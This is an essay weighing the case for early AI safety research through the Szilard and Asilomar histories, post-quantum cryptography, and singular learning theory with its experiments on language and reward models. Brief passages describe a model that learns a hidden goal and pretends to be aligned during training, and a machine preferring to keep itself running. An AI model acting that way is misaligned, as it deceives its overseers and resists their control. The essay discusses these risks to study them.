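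Computers can now check a formal proof line by line, so an error like Kempe's need not go unnoticed for long. But most safety methods rest on claims about what training will produce, not on theorems, and researchers test these methods by trying to break them. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that defences against inputs designed to fool a neural network were struggling to keep pace with new attacks. A defence that nobody has broken may be sound, or researchers may not have had enough time to break it.

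They also cite a report for the US Defense Department, which found that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They give the internet as a warning, because its designers built an academic tool without security in mind and decades of patches have not fully secured it. LeCun could agree with this, since he wants engineers to build safety into the design. The 75% figure is a reason to start before a machine is finished, but it gives less reason to start before anyone has begun designing it. It supports research now only if later systems inherit today's design choices.

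Hendrycks and colleagues also support the critics when they point out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware failed to carry over to software, long before software methods failed to carry over to neural networks. A sceptic can predict from this that methods for present networks will fail on whatever replaces them.

The argument about competition is more persuasive. Companies in a race skip safety work that takes time. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. If researchers have already developed a safety method, a company can adopt it easily and a regulator can reasonably require it. This argument holds even if superintelligence is far off and the method is imperfect, but the method must suit the machine that companies end up building.

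### Myths and moonshine

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) described the fear of AI as a religious story added to ordinary engineering. He argued that if cheap drones were killing people, it would hardly matter whether teenagers or an algorithm had sent them. He thought society should control the drones, and that the algorithm was speculative anyway.

Stuart Russell replied on the same website, Edge, in "Of Myths and Moonshine". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. By the usual account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell concluded that a breakthrough can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible. He granted that this did not prove AI would end the world, but he thought nobody should demand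 proof when a convincing argument was enough.

Russell's own argument doesn't depend on a particular design. He assumes only that a machine makes very good decisions in pursuit of an objective people have given it, and that the objective may not match what people value. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he adds that any sufficiently capable machine will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources. Because the argument is so general, it could hold for many designs, but it gives an engineer little idea of what to build.

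Rutherford's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident denials, including Ng's hundreds or thousands of years, but it gives little reason to expect a breakthrough soon, since anyone could collect examples of experts who were right to call something impossible. The "hours" also measure only the time until Szilard had an idea. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that the mechanisms Szilard was considering in the mid-1930s would not have worked. Physicists discovered uranium fission, which did work, in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Szilard therefore had almost twelve years' warning, and how he used it is one of the few available tests of whether starting early helps.

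### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

People often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), investigated whether this was true.

When Szilard began, physicists knew that nuclei held enormous energy but not how to release it. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and thought, correctly, that his chain reaction would not work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises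 Grace's conclusion that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep his work on it quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. AI researchers divide in much the same way over systems that do not yet exist.

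By March, experiments at Columbia had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard and his friends won promises of support from prominent physicists in Britain and America, but not from Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. A news report had misled the French into thinking Americans had already announced the crucial result. In April, Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Weart writes that the group's results prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

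Physicists did better at keeping dangerous results secret in 1940. Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. Later that year German scientists got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon in favour of a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. By the summer a committee of physicists, with no government involvement, was vetting American papers on fission before publication.

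MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard's five years of effort before the discovery of fission achieved almost nothing directly, and the secrecy that worked came after the discovery, when the war had made the danger believable. Bouchard could fairly claim this as support for waiting. But the 1939 scheme closely resembled the one Szilard had worked out in 1935, and he was ready to push it within weeks of the discovery because he had spent years on a problem that nobody else was working on.

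### The Asilomar conference

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, in 1972. The next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg put the experiment on hold after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, Herbert Boyer described methods that let scientists easily combine the DNA of any two organisms.

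Nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms might be. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to halt some experiments voluntarily, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the halt and recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made following such guidelines a condition of its grants.

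The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the precautions were never really tested. They did improve safety in laboratories, where many newcomers had no training in handling microbes. One precaution shows why methods need time. Scientists developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that they believed could not survive outside the laboratory, but it later proved hardier.

Grace also asks how much the guidelines would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and precautions halve the rate. The precautions prevent half the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroys civilisation. This applies Irving's point about irreversible failure to biology.

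Asilomar is weak evidence for starting early. The experiments that worried people were already possible, and Grace found no sign that the participants had prepared for any risk more than fifteen years away, or that anyone had foreseen the technique many years ahead. Scientists went from the first objection to a set of guidelines in about three years, with little earlier research on the risk. A critic could cite this as a case where waiting worked. However, the biologists all stopped their experiments while they considered the risk, which AI companies would find much harder to do.

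### Two cases out of how many?

To MIRI's credit, Grace's findings were quite unflattering to the popular versions of both stories, even though MIRI believed in early work on AI risk. The choice of cases is still a problem, because both are famous as successes and weren't drawn at random from a list of early warnings.

We could not learn much from two cases even if they were chosen at random. If early action succeeded only 22% of the time, two random cases would both be successes about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so even two clear successes would not comfortably rule out a rate that low. Neither Szilard nor Asilomar was a clear success. More cases are hard to find. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists only six that somewhat resemble AI, including these two. In a later study of the atomic bomb, Ord (2022) recommends treating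 its history "not as a map to one's destination" but as another traveller's account of a nearby land.

Physicists withheld the carbon measurement five years before the first bomb, which is a possible counterexample to the claim that nobody can usefully reduce the danger of a weapon before it exists. But Szilard and the biologists mostly worked on persuading colleagues to keep secrets or stop experiments, while AI safety researchers are mostly trying to invent technical methods. A closer comparison is the cryptographers who design codes to withstand future quantum computers.

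## The case that safety research is basic science

Some AI safety researchers regard their field as basic science about learning algorithms, and they expect its results to be useful beyond protecting against future systems, as has happened in cryptography. Cryptographers have spent thirty years designing defences against quantum computers powerful enough to break widely used encryption. Nobody has built such a computer, but the mathematics developed for those defences has other uses.

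### Codes for a computer that does not exist

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer quickly find the prime factors of a huge number. The codes that protect online banking and most other internet traffic have long relied on this problem, or a closely related one, being hard to solve. Small quantum computers now exist, but as far as the public knows, none is big enough to break these codes.

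Cryptographers went looking for problems that would defeat even a large one. In 2005 the computer scientist Oded Regev proposed a problem called learning with errors. Someone picks a secret list of numbers, s, and publishes many equations of the form

b = a · s + e (mod q),

where a is a random list that everyone can see, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover s. With them, nobody knows a fast method, even for a quantum computer. Regev proved that a fast method for typical cases would give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

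In 2011 Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan used the same problem to build fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could have an outside company analyse its patients' records without revealing them to the company. This is useful whether or not anyone builds a large quantum computer. Fear of quantum computers was only part of the motive, though, since Regev built on earlier lattice research that had other aims.

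The American standards agency, NIST, asked for candidate codes that could resist quantum computers in 2016, published its first three standards in August 2024 and chose a backup method in 2025. Its draft timetable would end government use of the vulnerable codes by 2035, and web browsers and messaging apps have begun to switch. Cryptographers also had a reason to hurry that AI safety researchers mostly lack, because a spy can record an encrypted message today and read it once a capable quantum computer exists.

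Some of the defences failed. SIKE, one of the candidates, reached a late round of NIST's competition in July 2022. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In April 2024, a paper appeared to show that a quantum computer could solve some versions of learning with errors, but other researchers found a mistake in it eight days later.

The main difference from AI safety is that Shor had written down every step of the attack. Cryptographers knew which problems to avoid, and they could check a proposed code against his algorithm decades before anyone could run it at full size. Nobody has a comparable description of how a superintelligence would cause harm. Cryptographers showed that people can build useful defences before a machine exists, but they already knew how the machine would break their codes.

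RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new non-profit that wants to follow the cryptographers' example anyway. Its founders are Vaikuntanathan, the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They argue that encryption was a cycle of breaking and patching until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met the definitions. They think researchers can study a machine that does not exist by working out the requirements any such machine would have to meet. This is still only a plan. Cryptographers took years to define "secure", and "safe" is probably harder to define because it depends on what people want as well as on what an attacker can compute.

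### The argument in four steps

Most proponents of the basic-science view have no known attack to defend against, so they start from the weaker assumption that future systems will get their behaviour from training, as present ones do.

1. A claim that a system is safe covers situations in which nobody has tested it.
2. Tests alone cannot establish such a claim, because many different networks would pass the same tests.
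3. Researchers therefore need to know why training produces one of these networks and not another.
4. Nobody knows this yet. It is an open question about learning algorithms, and the answer would be valuable whether or not anyone builds AGI.

Part of the trouble with tests is that even thousands of them can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so passing 3,000 tests without a failure makes it reasonable to believe that the model fails less than once in a thousand times. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still fail in almost a thousand of them. The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the tests, and where they don't, it puts no limit on the failure rate.

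More testing does not remove the second difficulty. Take three training examples in which the right answer equals the input: 1 → 1, 2 → 2 and 3 → 3. The rule f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

g(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the extra part is zero at 1, 2 and 3. With c = 1, this rule gives 10 when x is 4. A test at 4 would catch it, but infinitely many other rules pass that test too and go wrong at 5.

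*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match a neural network's training data and still differ on other inputs. Which one the network learns depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. Engineers influence this bias when they choose the network's shape, the order of the data or the size of the training steps, but they usually make these choices to improve performance, with little idea of how else they are changing what the network learns.

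In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a non-profit that applies mathematics to AI alignment, describes the case that worries safety researchers most. Two models behave well in training, one because it has learned the intended goal and the other because it has learned a different goal and is pretending. Their training records could be identical, and their behaviour would differ only after release. Hoogland also points out that nearly every current alignment method is an ordinary training method with different data. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at maths when the data are maths problems with checkable answers, and more agreeable when the data are people's preferences. If he is right, it is hard to study alignment without studying learning.

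### Whether safety needs a theory

The third step is the weakest, because people have used many things safely without understanding them. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century before anyone had a good account of how they worked, and learned the safe doses from experience. A company might also manage without a theory of training by keeping a model in a closed environment, watching what it does, or inspecting the finished network.

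Experience is a good guide when later cases resemble earlier ones, as one patient resembles another. Defenders of safety research reply that powerful AI will not stay within the range of past experience. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares it to steam engines, which tinkerers improved for decades without a theory. As the engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, they began to kill people. Hoogland describes a steamboat boiler that exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, did not yet exist when a parliamentary committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron.

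Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention both steam engines and nuclear power, but nuclear power supports their case better, because nobody could have run a reactor safely by trial and error alone. Engineers could adopt wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests for steam engines without any thermodynamics, and these are the sort of practical measures a sceptic would recommend. Sadi Carnot, who laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, was studying performance, specifically how much work an engine could get out of its heat.

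Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objection that networks may be too complicated for anyone to understand in the way safety requires. They concede that this is "quite plausible", but answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, and that astronomers once thought the inside of a star was beyond their reach. The first answer shows that some understanding is possible, but a safety claim might need much more. Failure to reach that level of understanding would weaken the argument about safety more than the argument about basic science, since a partial theory of learning would still be worth having.

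### The British agenda

Many of the questions in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda are plainly about learning, not only about hypothetical machines. AISI asks why some sizes of training step work better than others, why a few numbers inside a language model grow far larger than the rest, and why performance improves so regularly with more data and computing power. It also asks about the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. AISI criticizes most explanations of such failures as stories told after the fact, and says a proper theory would have predicted the failures.

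Little is known about how the order of training data affects a model's behaviour. Suppose engineers divide the data into K parts and feed them in one at a time, in random order. There are K! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten parts. An open question in the agenda is whether anyone can predict, or even put a limit on, how much the finished model's behaviour would vary with the order. The answer would be as useful to a company training a translation program as to people worried about extinction.

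Other questions would probably occur only to someone worried about safety. How quickly does a model forget its safety training when a customer trains it further on something else? Can a learning algorithm do well in a world where some mistakes are permanent? Could researchers define a measurement that rises when a model pursues a hidden goal? Some of these are still good questions about learning. But researchers have so far seen models hide goals mainly in experiments designed to look for it, and the last question would matter much less if this behaviour turned out to be rare.

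### Resolution

Irving co-founded Resolution in 2026 with colleagues from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, including Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment. They first called it Sequent. They want to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Resolution's founders make a version of the four-step argument. They say that AI companies mostly react to problems, using methods that work but give little idea of when they will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want reasons to think that good behaviour in tests will carry over to long tasks in the real world. They call the understanding of deep learning "an unfinished scientific project", and they argue that a very complete theory would solve some alignment problems outright, because researchers could rule out certain outcomes from the data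 and the training method alone.

They also want proofs that a training method becomes safe as training time and data grow. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms. None exist for neural networks, and Resolution is not trying to find one. Its researchers plan to make assumptions about training that may not be strictly true, prove what follows, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. This is normal in applied mathematics, but it means a theorem alone would not establish that a real system is safe.

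Their launch announcement names five areas of research.

| Area | What researchers would study |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise work too difficult for them to check, for example by having AI systems debate |
| Learning theory | How data and training produce behaviour, using tools such as singular learning theory |
| Heuristic arguments | What a model knows, and how to estimate the chance of very rare behaviour |
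| Game theory | How systems with their own aims act towards each other |
| Personas | Simple patterns underlying a model's varied behaviour |

The founders expect these areas to help each other. For example, learning theory could warn researchers if a debate between two AI systems has a safe outcome in theory that practical training would not reach. They admit that every one of their bets could fail.

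Coefficient Giving, the American funder once called Open Philanthropy, has since given Resolution a grant of $160 million. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The grant makes the basic-science argument matter more, because it is far larger than the few million dollars Bouchard would spend on AGI safety at the start. Until results come in, the grant is evidence only that one rich funder finds the argument persuasive.

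### Bush, Stokes and Pasteur

Whether all this counts as basic science depends on the definition. The most influential definition comes from Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War. His 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, described basic research as "performed without thought of practical ends". Bush argued that new products and cures ultimately depend on such research, so the government should pay for it and leave scientists free to follow their curiosity. AI safety research is not basic in this sense, because the field exists only to serve a practical end.

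In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton, argued that Bush had treated two separate questions as one: whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a practical use in mind.

| | No practical use in mind | Practical use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
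| Does not seek it | Careful cataloguing, such as a guide to birds | Thomas Edison's work on electric light |

In the 1850s a manufacturer asked Pasteur why his beetroot alcohol kept going bad. Pasteur found that microbes were spoiling it, and the investigation helped start microbiology. Stokes called this kind of work use-inspired basic research.

Much of the British agenda resembles Pasteur's research, in that it starts from a practical worry and investigates how learning works in general. But a lot of AI safety work is closer to Edison's. When Bouchard (2025) attacked effective altruists' focus on AGI in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one reader replied that most of the work consisted of testing models for dangerous abilities, writing company safety policies, tracking computing power, studying the insides of models and looking for bad behaviour in present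 ones. Of these, only the study of models' insides is clearly a search for fundamental understanding. The rest may well be useful, but funders can't justify it by pointing to the part that resembles Pasteur's work.

### Uses that nobody planned

Defenders of basic science often say that nobody can predict where it will be useful. The best evidence comes from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allocates money by disease. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced more than 150,000 NIH grants to the papers they supported and then to the patents that cited those papers.

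A simple count of patents could mislead, since the NIH may give more money to fields that were about to succeed anyway. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Reviewers rank each application against others in its scientific field, and each institute then pays for its applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, a field can win or lose a few grants for reasons that have little to do with quality. Using this variation in funding, they estimated that an extra $10 million produced 2.7 more patents by private companies. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

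This is good evidence that research with a practical aim can have benefits well beyond that aim. How far this applies to AI safety is less clear. A cancer grant that leads to an arthritis drug has still produced medicine, whereas the basic-science argument is that safety research would be useful even if the dangers it addresses do not exist. Patents are also a rough measure of value, and less than 5% of the grants had contributed to a patent on an approved drug even after twenty years. There seems to be no similar estimate for AI safety research, so its defenders have to rely on particular examples.

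### Value without the original aim

A practical aim need not make research less useful to others. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a report on an earlier study of the NIH, about 35% of grants aimed at a disease led to patents, compared with 30% of other grants. These figures count grants that led to any patent, so they are only indirect evidence about uses of the research beyond its original aim.

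One test of whether a safety result is basic science is whether anybody would want it if AGI were never built. A theory that predicts how a network behaves on unfamiliar data would pass easily. For example, a hospital that buys a program to read X-rays needs to know whether it will work on a different make of scanner, which is a small-scale question about generalisation. A proof that two superhuman debaters would end up telling the truth is less likely to pass. It might interest theorists who study what computers can check efficiently, but much of its value depends on somebody building the debaters. The basic-science defence is therefore stronger for Resolution's learning theory than for some of its work on oversight.

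### Open results

Much of the benefit of basic science comes from people who had no part in the research. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, reports that 8.4% of NIH grants between 1980 and 2007 produced patents directly, mostly for hospitals and universities. A larger share, 30.8%, produced research that companies' patents cited, so companies mostly learned by reading what the scientists had published.

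RESI promises to share its ideas early, and Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly after checking whether a result could do harm. This check matters because knowledge of how networks learn could also help companies build more powerful ones. Medical researchers rarely have to worry that publishing their work will worsen the disease they study. The more often safety researchers withhold results, even for good reasons, the less they can claim the public benefits of open science.

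### Patience

AI safety research resembles basic science least in its timetable. Only 20% of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on course to reach almost 40%, which is still a minority. Resolution's founders are thinking about a much shorter period, and they describe the challenge of influencing the largest models in the next two or three years as immense.

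Their plan to automate much of the research, with people of good judgement directing many models at once, could greatly shorten the delays. The founders say they are not confident it will work in time.

Bush warned that under pressure for quick results, applied research "invariably drives out pure". Resolution's founders stayed out of the AI companies partly because they worried about a similar pull towards urgent work on the next model, and they expect to feel it inside their own organisation too.

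The two main defences of the field are also strongest under different timetables. If superintelligence is two years away, the case for urgent safety work is strong, but slow discoveries about learning will mostly come too late to help. If it is thirty years away, those discoveries have time to become useful, but the emergency that attracted the money is much less pressing. Because nobody knows the date, a funder can reasonably support research for both reasons, but should not count the full value of each at once.

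### If nobody knows how AGI will work

Sceptics can accept most of the basic-science argument and still object to a separate field. Suppose physicists thought that the universe might suddenly end and that people might be able to prevent it. To find out whether the danger was real, how soon it might come and what would help, they would first need the correct fundamental theory of physics. A government that set aside $10 billion to reduce the risk would therefore be funding the same physics it already funds. Likewise, if nobody knows how AGI will work, research to reduce its risks is just ordinary research on minds and learning, and calling it risk reduction only adds a reason to spend more on it.

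The argument depends on the premise that AGI will require science nobody has yet, which Bouchard also believes. She adds that there are far too many possibilities to prepare for them all. If so, research on present models would reveal little about AGI, just as a huge investment thirty years ago in AI programs built from hand-written rules would probably have revealed little about language models.

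Defenders of safety research as basic science don't need to know how AGI will be designed if they can assume that it will learn from data. That assumption doesn't depend on language models, since LeCun's proposed alternative would also learn from data. AI researchers can train a thousand small networks and observe how they behave, whereas physicists who doubt string theory can't experiment on a universe known to be made of strings. Some findings from small networks will surely not apply to later systems, but it would be surprising if none applied.

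Even if its premise is true, the collapse argument implies that safety research is about as valuable as other basic science, not that it is wasted. Most critics of the research value it much less. But if the argument is right, defenders cannot use the size of the danger to justify a bigger budget. A donor who accepted it would compare a grant for learning theory with grants for neuroscience or physics, without counting possible prevention of extinction as an added benefit.

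A practical worry can still change which questions scientists ask. Brewers had been making alcohol for thousands of years, and chemists were already studying fermentation, when a spoiled batch of beetroot juice led Pasteur to examine it under a microscope. A researcher who wants a better product will usually care about a model's average performance, and may never ask how it behaves in one case in a million or how fast its safety training wears off. If ordinary computer scientists would have studied these questions anyway, the sceptic is right that a separate field is unnecessary. But the British agenda marks dozens of its questions as having no earlier work that its writers knew of, which suggests that computer scientists had not yet taken them up.

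## Mathematics that came from safety questions

Some theorems support the claim that safety questions force researchers into deeper mathematics, but the support is uneven. The most developed theory is older than safety research, which adopted it, and many of the newer theorems are about perfect debaters or untrained networks, which are very different from the models that companies sell.

### Flat valleys

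Singular learning theory studies which network a learning algorithm tends to select when many networks fit the data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, points out that large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are pure noise. A perfect fit therefore can't explain why a network does well on new data. The number of weights can't explain it either, because classical statistics treats each extra weight as more freedom to fit noise and so predicts that a network with billions of them will do badly.

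The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out an answer for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with probability spread over all possible settings of the weights and, as data arrive, moves it towards the settings that predicted the data well, without ever settling on a single one.

Consider a group of similar settings, the best of which has loss L. After n samples, the learner has multiplied the probability of that best setting by about e⁻ⁿᴸ. But the number of good settings nearby matters too. With n samples the learner can hardly distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so they all share in the group's success. The volume of settings within ε of the best loss shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Putting ε = 1/n and multiplying the two factors gives the group a total probability proportional to about e⁻ⁿᴸ × n^(−λ). The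 negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and the learner prefers the group with the lowest F. The logarithm is the natural one, and Watanabe's full theorem has some smaller terms as well.

An example with a single weight w shows what λ measures. If the loss is w², the settings with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. Both losses have the same minimum, but w⁴ is flatter around it, so its range of good settings is ten times as wide.

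A weight that makes no difference adds nothing to λ. Hoogland gives the example of a dead neuron, one that never switches on. Its output is always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network does. If the data determined all d weights, each would contribute 1/2 and λ would be d/2, which is the classical answer. Neural networks have a lot of redundancy, so their λ is smaller.

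Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable error, is about λ/n. A network with a billion weights can therefore generalise like a much smaller one. For Bayesian learners, this explains why huge networks need not overfit.

### When the less accurate solution wins

The formula for F trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 5. Its advantage in accuracy is 0.01 × n, and the simpler solution's advantage is 5 × log n.

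| Samples (n) | Accuracy advantage | Simplicity advantage | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 23.0 | Simpler |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simpler |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | About even |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | More accurate |

The preference is very strong on both sides of the crossing. At 1,000 samples the difference is 24.5, so the odds in favour of the less accurate solution are e^24.5 to one, or more than 40 billion to one.

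Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this result to argue that good training data may not be enough. The data might describe exactly the behaviour a company wants, including its exceptions and fine distinctions, so that this behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Until there are enough data, training could still produce a model that follows a shortcut instead, because the shortcut is simpler and gets most cases right.

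But simplicity can also help. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment on small transformers that could either learn a general method or memorise the training tasks. The general method had the lower estimated λ. Ordinary training approached it first and moved to memorising later, much as the formula would suggest. In this case, the simple solution was the one most people would want. As Levine says, the theory gives no reason to think that simple solutions are usually the intended ones, or that they usually aren't.

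### What the theory leaves out

Watanabe developed singular learning theory before safety researchers took it up. He published his book on it in 2009 and relied on a theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka had published in 1964. The theory is therefore poor evidence that safety questions create new mathematics, though it is better evidence that they lead people to mathematics most of machine learning had ignored. Researchers around Murfet and Timaeus have since added a way to estimate λ near a single trained network, whereas Watanabe's theorem gives one value for the whole model. They have also started to test the theory on language models.

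A bigger limitation is that companies train models by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights, and nobody has proved that it ends up where a Bayesian learner would put most of its probability. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its link to ordinary training as conjecture. Hoogland openly acknowledges this. His group treats training as if it were Bayesian, makes predictions, and checks whether they hold in real networks. That is a reasonable way to do science, but the theorems alone don't guarantee anything about a real model.

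Even the Bayesian result about λ/n covers only new data of the same kind as the training data, and safety researchers mostly worry about data of a different kind. Levine describes a program trained to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to move right, and when someone moved the coin, it went right anyway. Levine reduces this to one dimension and asks how often a trained network will follow the coin rather than just go right. For networks of finite size, this was still an open problem in September 2026, even with only two hidden neurons.

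### Tests on language models

A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, so it should be possible to round the weights coarsely without doing much harm. Engineers often do this to fit a model onto a phone, restricting each weight to a limited number of values. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* on Pythia, a family of language models with downloadable copies saved throughout training. For models of up to 6.9 billion weights, they estimated λ at many points in training and measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the higher the estimate, the finer the rounding had to be, and the relation was nearly linear (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

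This is encouraging, but less impressive than 0.98 sounds. Both quantities rise during training, so some correlation was likely anyway, and Urdshals and colleagues left part of the training run out of the fit. Nobody knows the true λ of a model this large, and the estimates depend on the estimation program's settings.

Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) reported a harder test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how a Pythia model with a billion weights performs a simple task, closing nested brackets in the right order. First they identified which parts of the model perform this task, without using singular learning theory. They switched off each of the model's 144 components in turn, ran further checks, and assigned 26 of them to a circuit with five stages. Then they measured how far each component's weights could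 move before the model's predictions changed. If the theory is a good guide to a network's inner workings, the components that matter most should be the ones whose weights can move least.

At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated λ partly matched their ranking by the damage from switching each one off, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, though Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for that kind of text.

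Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ, which is to draw random weights near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises. At standard settings, the sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws were not usefully close to the trained network. When the researchers kept the draws close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, like w². In one measurement, the non-quadratic part was about 0.03% of the total. The quadratic part can be calculated with much older methods based on curvature. The number of directions that counted as constrained also kept growing as the measurement became finer, so the estimate of λ never settled on one value.

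This result comes from one model and one artificial task, but it suggests that some earlier estimates for large models may not have measured the theorem's λ, and that the most distinctive part of the theory may add little near a trained network.

### Choosing the data

The theory has also produced a tool for working backwards from a desired change in a model to the training data that would cause it. *Patterning* (2026) proposed the method, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers with plenty of formatting, whether or not they are correct, and the chatbots trained with them learn to write that way.

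Wang and colleagues took many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. The training data had about 74,500 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For each pair, they checked whether the copies that did better on it also did better on the RM-Bench benchmark. This let them estimate how the model's results would change if the pair counted for more. They then worked backwards from the result they wanted, a model that does better when style points to the wrong answer and worse when style points to the right one. They solved for the weight each pair should have and trained again. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, which meant swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

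Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the questions with misleading style and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on those where style helped. The model now relied less on style, as intended, but its overall score barely changed.

The new weights on the training pairs had a side effect. Accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless requests that a chatbot ought to answer, in cases where style pointed to the right answer. Wang and colleagues examined the weights and found that they had sharply reduced the influence of 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. Restoring those pairs to normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. A company that curates data by hand would find it hard to trace a fault to its source this way.

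The same benchmark set the target and measured success, so the 14.2-point gain probably overstates how well the method works. A rival method that does not use singular learning theory, and instead suppresses features inside the model that respond to formatting, had gained 13.2 points on a different reward model. The theory has led to a method that works about as well as the alternative, which is respectable for a first attempt at this size but doesn't show that the theory was needed.

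### Arguments for a judge who cannot follow everything

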